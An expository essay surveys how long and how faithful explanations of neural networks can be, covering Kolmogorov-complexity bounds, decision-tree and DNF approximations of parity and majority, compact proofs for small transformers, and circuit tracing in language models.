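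The argument uses "expert system" in different senses in steps 3 and 4. The evidence for step 4 is that the systems people built were disappointing. That is good evidence about the rules that specialists could put into words and engineers could write down by hand, but little evidence about rules nobody has found yet. If "expert system" in step 3 covers every exact text with steps a person can follow, it also covers a logical twin, which is exactly as capable as its network, so step 4 would be false in this sense. If "expert system" means only a flat list of if-then rules, step 3 is false, because many readable texts, including ordinary computer programs, are not flat lists.

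Cheng argues that discrete rules, however numerous, can't capture continuously coupled variables, which define each other. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force applied earlier, which depends on the earlier angle.

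This is a fair point about a finite list of cases with a fixed action for each, but it doesn't apply to finite texts in general. The equations x = 1 − y/2 and y = 1 − x/2 define x and y in terms of each other, and their only solution is x = y = 2/3. The condition that fixed Z at 1/3 defines Z in terms of itself. Cheng mentions that motor scientists describe skills with differential equations, which are also short texts about continuously coupled variables. So the argument assumes flat rules, or something close to them.

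A program can contain a complete description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own source code. Cheng argues that an LLM couldn't explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself, but the theorem limits what such a system can prove.

Even if some capabilities were impossible to explain, they might not be exactly the valuable ones. A network that has memorised a million random labels has no short explanation, and its ability is worthless. Expert systems can be explained, and Cheng acknowledges that they were useful in some narrow fields.

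A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Engineers often use neural networks for tasks where nobody has managed to write good enough rules by hand, so people probably can't yet explain many of the networks' most valuable abilities, even if short explanations exist.

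## How much error a shorter explanation must contain

The third premise of the argument for blow-up is that an explanation must agree with the network on every input. Many readers would accept some mistakes in exchange for a much shorter text. How much error they must accept for a given reduction in length varies enormously between functions and formats.

### Limits that hold in every format

Rao studies this trade-off without fixing a format, by using Kolmogorov complexity to measure an explanation's length. For a network that computes a function f, let

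E(k) is the smallest error of any explanation of at most k bits, and L(δ) is the length in bits of the shortest explanation with error at most δ.

These describe the same curve with the axes swapped. Rao's complexity gap theorem is about the point where the error reaches zero. If an explanation g has Kolmogorov complexity K(g) smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

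An exact explanation therefore needs K(f) bits. No explanation needs more, so L(δ) is at most K(f) for every δ. The theorem limits how far a function can be compressed, but it doesn't imply that any explanation must be longer than the network. Rao says the result shows that nothing simpler than "the model itself" can explain a model perfectly. That is true only if "the model" means the function it computes, since a huge network can compute a function as simple as parity.

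The theorem guarantees only one wrong input. A simple argument gives a better figure. Suppose that the network answers yes or no, and that g is wrong on m of the possible n-bit inputs. We can make g exact by adding a list of those m inputs and an instruction to reverse the answer for them. The list takes mn bits, so if we ignore small terms,

K(f) ≤ K(g) + mn, and therefore m ≥ (K(f) − K(g)) / n.

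The earlier example was a network with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and a million 16-bit weights. If its function is as complex as possible, describing it exactly takes 16 million bits, and a 16,000-bit explanation, about a page of text, must be wrong on roughly 16,000 combinations of input values. But there are 2^1000 possible combinations, so the gap theorem does not rule out a one-page explanation that is wrong too rarely for anyone to notice.

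Proving that the error must be larger takes a different argument. If many functions differ from each other on many inputs, one explanation can be close to only a few of them, so most of them need long explanations. Rao applies this idea to random functions, whose output on each of the 2ⁿ inputs is set by a coin flip. Rao claims that for nearly every such function, all explanations of up to almost 2ⁿ bits are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That length is too high, because a text that lists the correct outputs for 60% of inputs and answers "no" for the rest needs only about 0.6 · 2ⁿ bits and is wrong on about 20% of inputs. Rao's proof does work for lengths up to about 0.18 · 2ⁿ bits.

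That is still exponential in the number of inputs. But a network that computes a random function must contain about 2ⁿ bits, so the bound only requires the explanation to be about a fifth as long as the network.

Rao's results on smooth functions also need careful interpretation. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. To approximate such a function of d inputs between 0 and 1, Rao divides the input space into a grid and lists one output value per cell. Keeping the error to at most δ everywhere takes about (L·√d / 2δ)^d cells. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is 225 cells for two inputs and about 10¹⁵ for ten.

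Rao concludes that the complexity of explaining these functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the number of cells is only an upper bound, from a method that has to work for every Lipschitz function. A function that always outputs 0 is Lipschitz, and one line explains it however many inputs it has. This function also contradicts Rao's lower bound, which is stated for all Lipschitz functions. Even if that bound held, it would be only about d·log₂(L/δ) bits, or 43 bits in the example with ten inputs.

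For the hardest functions in the class, the growth is exponential. The ten-dimensional input space can be divided into 10¹⁰ cells with sides of 0.1, and a function can have a bump in the middle of each cell that goes either up or down by 0.05. There are 2^(10¹⁰) ways to choose the directions, and an explanation with an error below 0.05 everywhere can fit only one of them, so some of these functions need explanations of about 10 billion bits. A network that computes one of them exactly also needs about 10 billion bits. A network with a million 16-bit weights can't compute such a function, so the bound for the hardest functions doesn't apply to it.

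### A limit based on performance

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) derive a limit from how well a model performs at its task. Their setting includes language models, which assign probabilities to possible outputs and then sample from them. For a given input x, they call an explanation e completely faithful if a fixed program can use e to calculate the probability Q(y|x) of every output y to any desired precision.

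If we measure everything in bits and leave out a constant and a logarithmic term, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of e ≥ C(y|x).

The right side is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The first term is small when the model gives y a high probability. Its average over real inputs and outputs is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

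The proof uses data compression. Anyone who has e can calculate the probabilities and use them to design a code that gives likely outputs short code words. The code word for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, e and the code word are enough to reconstruct y from x, so their total length can't be much below that of the shortest program that does so.

Suzuki and Wang average this inequality over the task and call the result a quadrilemma. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, its explanations can't be both short and completely faithful.

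The inequality is valid, but the minimum length it sets is modest. A program can always produce y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. A reply of 1,000 characters, at 7 bits per character, has a complexity of at most about 7,000 bits. So the inequality never requires the explanation for that input to be much longer than 1,000 characters. Reading 1,000 characters takes about 55 seconds at 238 words per minute, the speed that Suzuki and Wang cite. Reading the weights of a small language model with 7 billion parameters would take about 14 years at that speed.

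If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, an explanation can satisfy the inequality by quoting the reply. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest one needed for a single input, apart from a constant. Applying the inequality to many inputs at once can give a stronger bound. A thousand replies of 1,000 characters with no pattern in common could require an explanation of up to 7 million bits. But the bound grows at most in proportion to the total length of the replies, and it cannot exceed the complexity of the model, since the model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation.

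Sometimes the inequality barely constrains the explanation. Suppose a model simulates 7,000 fair coin flips. A typical output has complexity of about 7,000 bits, but a perfect model gives each output a probability of 2^(−7000), so the first term is already 7,000. The explanation "flip a fair coin 7,000 times" is short and completely faithful. The bound is large only if the right outputs are hard to produce with a short program and the model still predicts them confidently.

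Suzuki and Wang expect this to hold for language and images, but they can't calculate the complexities. Their evidence is that nobody managed to generate good text before large language models, and they acknowledge that this supports only a hypothesis. Their inequality also applies only to completely faithful explanations. They leave to future work the question of how much allowing a small error would shorten an explanation.

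### Three cases for decision trees

More precise answers are available for particular formats. Bressan and colleagues consider a yes-or-no function and a fixed class of simple questions that a decision tree may ask. They ask how deep the tree must be to achieve a given error ε under a given distribution of inputs. They prove that if the class has a finite VC dimension, which limits the number of ways its questions can split up a set of points, exactly one of the following is true.

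1. The function is not approximable: under some distribution, trees of any depth have an error that stays above some positive level.
2. It is approximable but not interpretable: trees can get as accurate as desired under every distribution, but no formula in ε alone limits the depth they need.
3. It is uniformly interpretable: one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε above 0.

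By the theorem, if some bound on tree depth depends only on the permitted error ε and holds for every distribution, then a constant bound works too. This rules out functions whose trees must get gradually deeper as ε shrinks, say in proportion to log(1/ε), whatever the distribution.

Their main example is a function that decides whether a point lies inside a ball of radius 1. If every question in a tree compares the same coordinate with a threshold, the function is not approximable, because the tree can't distinguish points that differ only in their other coordinates. If the questions can cut space along any flat surface, trees can approximate the ball as closely as desired. But they need more cuts as the data concentrate near the ball's surface, so the function is not interpretable.

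The function becomes uniformly interpretable if no data lie within a gap of width μ just outside the ball. A polyhedron whose surface lies in the gap then separates the points inside the ball from those outside it, and a tree can check its faces one at a time. In two dimensions, a polygon with 8 sides is enough for a gap of 0.1, and one with 23 sides is enough for a gap of 0.01.

The fixed depth depends on the function and the questions, and it can be huge. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a polyhedron that fits into a gap of 0.1 has more than 10¹⁴⁰ faces, because each face cuts off only a tiny part of the surrounding sphere. Other trees may be smaller than one that checks the faces in turn, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them is small.

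The proof links average error to worst-case error. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d, possibly a different one each time, is right at least 60% of the time. By the minimax theorem from game theory, we can then choose a tree at random in such a way that, for any single input, it is right with a probability of about 60%. If we draw enough trees this way, their majority vote is right on every input in any given finite set, and the number of trees needed doesn't depend on the size of the set. We can merge these trees into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each end point of the first, and so on.

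So mediocre average accuracy under every distribution is enough to guarantee a perfect tree for any finite set of inputs, though that tree can be very deep. Bressan and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to any class of questions. If trees of depth 3 are right 60% of the time under every distribution, the bound guarantees a tree with 1% error and a depth of at most about 590.

We learn little about length from the theorem when the set of inputs is finite. In another of their examples, the function decides whether a whole number is positive, and the only questions allowed are "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on. If 0 comes up half the time and the numbers from 1 to n share the other half equally, a tree must test for at least half of the n numbers to be right 75% of the time. No fixed depth is enough for every n, so the function is not interpretable. But if no input can be larger than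 a million, the same function counts as uniformly interpretable, with a constant depth of a million questions.

Every digital input comes from a finite set. If the inputs have n bits and a tree may test any bit, every function has an exact tree of depth n. Every function is therefore uniformly interpretable, including parity, whose tree has 2ⁿ end points. Whether a network has a short tree depends entirely on the constant. Bressan and colleagues prove the same three-way division for other measures of size, including circuit size, and these have the same limitation.

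### Parity and majority

Allowing errors doesn't let a decision tree approximate parity with less depth when all inputs are equally likely. A tree with depth below n, the number of input bits, leaves at least one bit untested on every path, and flipping that bit changes the parity but not the tree's answer. The tree is therefore wrong on exactly half of the inputs. For 100 bits, the error stays at 50% through depth 99 and can fall to zero at depth 100.

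This sudden drop is a problem for the idea that longer explanations always bring diminishing returns. Rao proves that, for Lipschitz functions, each extra bit beyond some length reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did, and uses this to support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the error is zero from K(f) bits onwards, so the theorem is trivially true there and doesn't limit sudden drops at shorter lengths.

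Allowing errors shortens a DNF more. In *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, Yang and Tan (2020) describe a simple way to approximate parity. It splits the bits into two halves and outputs "odd" if at least one half contains an odd number of ones. This is wrong only when both halves are odd, which happens for a quarter of all inputs. With 50 bits, each half needs 2²⁴ rules, for a total of about 34 million, compared with 563 trillion in the exact list. Deleting half of the exact rules would also give an error of 25%, but would leave 281 trillion.

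In *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, Blais and Tan (2013) extend this to any error ε below one half, using 2^((1−2ε)n) rules, and prove that one can't do much better. For any fixed ε, the number of rules therefore grows exponentially with n. When the error is small, the construction can save nothing over the exact list. For example, with 50 bits and an error of 1%, both have 2⁴⁹ rules.

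The majority function, which decides whether more than half of the bits are ones, can by contrast be approximated with far fewer rules than its exact DNF needs. The exact DNF has a separate rule for every smallest possible majority. With 101 bits, that means every set of 51 bits, or about 2 × 10²⁹ rules. But O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) prove in *Approximation by DNF* that for any fixed error, 2^(c·√n) rules are enough for n bits, where the constant c depends on the error. They also show that this is the best possible apart from the constant.

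Yang and Tan explain a construction that builds the rules at random. Each rule checks w randomly chosen input bits and applies if all of them are ones. There are about 0.69 · 2^w rules, and the list outputs yes if at least one applies. If half of the input bits are ones, each rule applies with probability 2^(−w), and the chance that at least one applies is about 50%. With a few more ones, each rule becomes noticeably more likely to apply, since all w of its conditions are more likely to hold, and the list usually outputs yes. With a few fewer, it usually outputs no.

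For 101 bits and w = 10, the list has about 710 rules, and its average accuracy, calculated from the formula, is about 73%. With w = 20, there are about 727,000 rules, and the accuracy is about 83%. Both lists are tiny compared with 2 × 10²⁹ rules, but they make many mistakes, and the longer one is already more than most people would read.

| Function of n bits | Rules in an exact DNF | Rules with a fixed error ε |
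|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | about 2^((1−2ε)n) |
| Majority | about 0.8 · 2ⁿ/√n | 2^(c·√n) |
| Nearly every function | about 2ⁿ/(log n · log log n) | at least c · 2ⁿ/n |

The last row contains results that Blais and Tan cite or prove. Parity has the longest exact DNF of any function, but it is exponentially easier to approximate than nearly all other functions. A comparison of formats by exact size may therefore not hold once some error is allowed.

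Part of the reason majority gains so much more than parity is probably that single bits rarely matter in a majority vote. The total influence of a function is the average number of bits that would change its output if flipped individually. It is n for parity, because flipping any bit always changes the output, but only about 0.8·√n for majority, or 8 for 101 bits, because a single bit matters only when the vote is as close as possible.

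A low total influence does not guarantee that a function has a short approximate rule list, even if the function is also monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes the answer from yes to no. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had conjectured something close to the opposite, which O'Donnell and Wimmer disproved. They constructed a monotone function whose total influence is at most proportional to log n, far lower than that of majority, but for which any DNF with an error of 1% needs at least 2^(c·n/log n) rules.

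A simple way to shorten an existing rule list is to delete its longest rules. A rule with more than w conditions applies to fewer than one in 2^w random inputs. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) points out that deleting all such rules from a list of s rules therefore adds an error of at most s/2^w. In a list of 1,000 rules, deleting every rule with more than 20 conditions changes the answer for less than 0.1% of inputs. This doesn't help with parity, where every rule is long and there are far too many of them.

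### Which inputs count

These error rates all apply when every combination of bits is equally likely. Real data are rarely distributed that way, and the same explanation can be much more or much less accurate under another distribution.

Suppose each of 100 bits is a one 0.1% of the time. Most inputs are then all zeros, and the explanation "always even" gives the correct parity about 91% of the time. A decision tree that asks no questions is therefore more accurate on these inputs than a 99-question tree is on uniform inputs. In practice, a short explanation of a network that computes a complex function may work well because the data are simple.

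The random rule lists for majority show the opposite effect, with their mistakes concentrated on close votes. When the vote is 51 to 50, the list of 710 rules is right only about 53% of the time, and the list of 727,000 rules about 57%. If 60 of the 101 bits are ones, even the shorter list is right about 98% of the time. Someone using such an explanation to check disputed elections would find it least reliable on the close votes they care about.

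If the distribution of inputs changes but no input becomes more than K times as likely as before, an explanation's average error can grow by a factor of at most K. An explanation with an error of 0.1% on test data therefore has an error of at most 1% on new data if K is 10. If K is 1,000, the limit gives no guarantee, because the error could be as high as 100%.

A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem because, as Rao notes, the average error under any distribution cannot exceed the worst-case error. For numerical outputs, such a guarantee can still allow approximation. The grid for Lipschitz functions, for example, is never off by more than δ. For yes-or-no outputs, a single wrong answer makes the worst-case error as large as it can be, so only an exact explanation can give a useful guarantee.

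Bressan and colleagues allow a different tree for each distribution, so they can get low error under every distribution without demanding exactness. A single explanation with low error under every distribution must be exact, because a distribution could consist entirely of one input that the explanation gets wrong.

Rare inputs can matter a great deal even if they hardly affect the average error. Imagine a network that decides loan applications by a simple rule, except that it approves every application with one particular 64-bit code in the reference field. If reference numbers are random, an explanation that omits the exception is wrong for at most about one application in 18 billion billion. An exact explanation would be only one line longer, but a search for the shortest explanation with an error below 0.1% would still leave that line out. The input would stop being rare if someone who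 knew the code started submitting applications with it.

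## How long explanations of trained networks have turned out to be

Researchers can limit the risk of mistakes on rare inputs by using an explanation to prove something about all inputs without trying each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers they had trained, and measured how the length of the proof depends on how much of the mechanism it uses.

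For language models, researchers usually count the parts of a diagram instead. Both methods measure an explanation that somebody found, so they give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. They can therefore show that a trained network has a short explanation, but they cannot rule one out.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no ReLU units and 8,320 weights. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

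The head gives each number a score that rises steadily with its size, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1 would. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 5, 12, 60, 31, almost all the weight falls on 60. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 59, 60 gets only about 77% of the weight and 59 gets about 23%, but the model usually still outputs 60.

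A proof about such a network consists of a program that calculates a number b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short and works for any weights in a network of this design, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The one-line explanation "it outputs the largest number" agrees with the network exactly when the network is right, so a proof that the network is at least 95% accurate also proves that this explanation is behaviourally faithful on at least 95% of inputs.

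The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of the network.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, which lets it treat an input as a mixture of simpler ones. The network is right on 5, 12, 60, 31 if it is right on all the simpler inputs, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 12, 12, 60, 31, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. This makes the number of cases roughly proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The program saves more work by reusing intermediate results and assuming the least favourable order of the numbers. When a check fails, the proof counts every input that depends on it as wrong, even though the network may get many of them right.

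Gross and colleagues had to use the attention mechanism itself to shorten the proof further. The attention head gives numbers far below the largest so little weight that what it copies from them hardly matters, so the program can use one worst-case assumption for all of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
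| Check at most three values at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also treat all small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The operations and free parameters are rounded to powers of two. The last column measures what the proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding.

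The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. After that, shortening the proof loses much more accuracy for the length it saves. The last proof should save work in larger networks, but in these small ones it is about as long as the third and guarantees less than half as much accuracy.

The proofs also do little to compress the network, as their free parameters show. The second proof leaves about 16,000 free parameters, twice as many as the network has weights, and even the last leaves about half as many as there are weights. A person following two million operations at one per second would need 24 days. The readable explanation is a paragraph long, and a computer has to connect it to the weights.

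### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length across their 151 networks. Some of these proofs replace the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern, in which the score depends only on the number the head is reading. In a typical network, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varies. When the ratio is higher, the simple pattern is more faithful to the network, and the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the true accuracy. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation.

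This is suggestive evidence that one can use the tightness of a guarantee to judge how mechanistically faithful an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many of the criteria into account, including accuracy and simplicity.

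The worst losses in accuracy come from parts of the network that nobody can explain. The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and found that the remainder looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the noise does little harm.

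But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the four matrices, which a shorter proof must avoid. The alternative is to bound the noise in each matrix separately and assume that it combines in the worst possible way.

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply the greatest amounts by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Compare differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
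| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

An error of 43 could outweigh a gap of six between two numbers. An error of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of scores, about 440, so this limit guarantees nothing.

The limit of 43 is about 23 times too high, which is a factor of a little over two per matrix. If the same factor applied to each matrix in a product of 40, the limit would be more than 10 trillion times too high. This is only an illustration, since a deeper network may contain structure that keeps errors small. But it shows how a proof could stay short while the error in its limit grows exponentially with the network's depth, making the guarantee worthless.

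Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't add up across layers. If so, a network could have a short explanation of its main mechanism but no short proof that nothing else matters. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but these would not provide the certainty that the proofs were meant to give.

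### Modular addition as numerical integration

These transformers had no ReLU units, but most of a language model's weights are typically in blocks of ReLU or similar units, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a network with an MLP of 512 ReLU units.

The network adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It is right on all 3,481 pairs. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. For a few values of k, all multiples of 2π/59, the network represents a number a as the point on a circle at angle ka. The attention layer averages the points for a and b, which gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The MLP then has to double the angle. The earlier researchers had run it on every input and confirmed that it does, but they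 had not established how.

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every unit deals mainly with one value of k. Each unit has an angle φ on its input side, and the corresponding angle on its output side is almost exactly 2φ. The units' angles are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one per unit. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral:

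∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and c is a possible answer. The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest score. One formula thus accounts for what would otherwise be a list of 512 units with their separate weights.

To check the formula, Yip and colleagues compared the network's sum with the integral. Over all inputs, the difference is 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on k. They then derived an upper bound on this error without running the inputs through the network, and got 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% is informative, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. Ignoring constant factors, running every input through the MLP takes 3,481 × 512 × 128, or about 228 million, operations. They wanted a method that takes only about 512 × 128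 + 3,481, or 69,000.

Much as in the previous example, the limit is loose because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that no errors cancel. A rectangle that is too wide often has a neighbour that is too narrow, so some errors do cancel, but Yip and colleagues know no quick way to calculate how much.

The formula is also incomplete. According to the earlier account, the network's scores should weaken for certain differences between a and b, because the averaged point then lies close to the centre of the circle. A formula without this weakening fits the trained network better, explaining 98% of the variation in its scores instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fainter signal in each unit, at twice its main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer in just those cases. A complete account therefore needs a second term but is still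 far shorter than a description of each unit.

Some networks trained on this task fit the account better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every unit had matching input and output frequencies. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies. So a short explanation of one trained network may not apply to another, even when the task is simple and the algorithm is known.

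### Circuits in language models

A language model has no single task with a known right answer, so researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. They look for a circuit, a small set of the model's parts and connections that is enough to produce the behaviour.

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers to predict Python code, using a method that favours small circuits. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right completion a probability of about 86% with every other part of the model frozen at its average value.

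The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well. One of the smallest determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 edges (individual weights). One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another records which kind it was. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output. The circuit performs the task almost perfectly without the rest of the model, and removing it severely damages the full model's performance.

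Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that a very long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new error is better evidence of a shared mechanism than one that only reproduces known outputs.

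However, these are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took a researcher about a day. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its components and the rest of the model. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts omitted from the simplified description add another 1,217. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

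Anthropic's researchers study ordinary models by first translating them into more readable parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a network trained to imitate them. This network has up to 10 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at each position in a text. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. With the largest replacement, the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

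For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues restore exact agreement by adding a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence each other and the output. The graph matches the model's output exactly, but only because it includes the corrections as error nodes, which contain whatever the features fail to explain. The researchers also keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

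Even for a short prompt, such a graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Reading 20,000 edges at one per second would take about five and a half hours, and the graph covers only one token of output. In practice, researchers group similar features and follow the main paths. For example, when the model completes an invented acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", a summary with three main paths shows how each of the last three words contributes its first letter.

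### How much of a model one prediction uses

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) measures how faithfulness depends on circuit size in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. It represents each model's computation on a passage as a graph whose edges are single operations, such as one attention head copying from one position to another. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a 100-token passage gives a graph with about 5 million edges. The method builds a circuit by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the connected edge that contributes most. At each size, the paper compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's.

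About 0.1% of the edges, or 5,000 in this example, are enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1% of the edges, the circuit recovers the most likely tokens that together make up 40% to 60% of the probability. After the first 10% of the probability, recovering each additional 10% multiplies the number of edges by a roughly constant factor.

In trained language models, the length of an explanation grows exponentially with its faithfulness. This growth stops at the full graph, which reproduces the output exactly and is only a hundred times as long as an explanation that uses 1% of the edges.

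*Sparse or Dense?* (2026) approaches the same trade-off from the other direction, by fixing the permitted error and counting the edges needed to reach it. The two approaches correspond to the two ways of reading Rao's curve of length against error, applied here to circuits. Kervadec and colleagues also find that the circuits tend to be larger when the model is uncertain or the next word is rare, so an average over easy words can make a model look simpler than it is in the cases that need explaining.

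The figures for circuit size have two weaknesses. First, the method selects edges by the size of their contribution, which doesn't prove that they cause the output, and a better method might find smaller circuits. Second, a single edge can stand for an entire MLP with thousands of neurons, so a reader with all 5,000 edges knows which operations matter but not what each one does.

The table puts the main results for language models side by side.

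| Behaviour | Parts counted | Length | Measure of faithfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a Python string, sparse model | single neurons, channels and weights | 12 nodes, 9 edges | performance with the rest frozen | almost perfect |
| Next token on any prompt, 18-layer model | features replacing the MLPs | up to 10 million features | same most likely token | 50% of prompts |
| Next token on one prompt, 18-layer model | active features and their links | hundreds of nodes, tens of thousands of edges | behaviour explained after pruning | 20% less than the full graph |
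| Next token on one passage, 7–14 billion parameters | attention and MLP operations | 1% of edges, about 50,000 for 100 tokens | probability recovered | 40–60% |

The lengths are not comparable, because a node can be one neuron or a feature defined by thousands of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They warn that the first measure counts a very simple thing the same as a very complicated one. Circuit sizes are counts of this kind. Compositional description length, which also includes the length of each part's description, would allow a fairer comparison, but none of these studies reports it.

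Some recent work on larger models doesn't measure behavioural faithfulness. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) find circuits among features in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their method uses regression to predict later features from earlier ones, with a penalty that keeps the number of links small. On benchmark networks with known circuits, it recovers the right links as accurately as slower methods. But they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, unlike methods that optimise for this directly.

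### Does the length grow with the size of the model?

None of these studies measures how much longer an explanation must get to stay equally faithful as models become larger or deeper. The argument for exponential blow-up is about that growth, so the evidence from trained networks is still indirect.

Gross and colleagues come closest to such a series. They trained additional transformers to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The table compares two methods, checking every input and using the proof that involves at most three values at a time.

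| Numbers in the input | Operations to check every input | Operations in the shorter proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

The computation needed for the brute-force check grows exponentially with input length. For 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The shorter proof takes less than two minutes, and its length grows only with the square of the input length. This trained network therefore has a proof of polynomial length that covers exponentially many possible inputs.

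But the proof's length was certain to grow polynomially, because Gross and colleagues designed the program that way. The open question was whether the guarantee would remain useful, and it gradually weakens. The networks also barely grow, since each additional number in the input adds only a few weights. Doubling the range of numbers from 64 to 128 does enlarge the network. For inputs of ten numbers, it also lengthens the proof about eightfold and lowers the guarantee from 91.4% to 88.2%. All of these networks have a single layer, so they provide no evidence about the effect of greater depth.

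Gao and colleagues' results suggest that explanations need not get longer as networks grow. When they made their language models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and the circuits for the 20 tasks became smaller. A wider model has more room to give each concept its own neuron. However, they did not vary the number of layers or the tasks. Larger models are useful because they can do harder things, and explanations of those could be much longer. Gao and colleagues report that they have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

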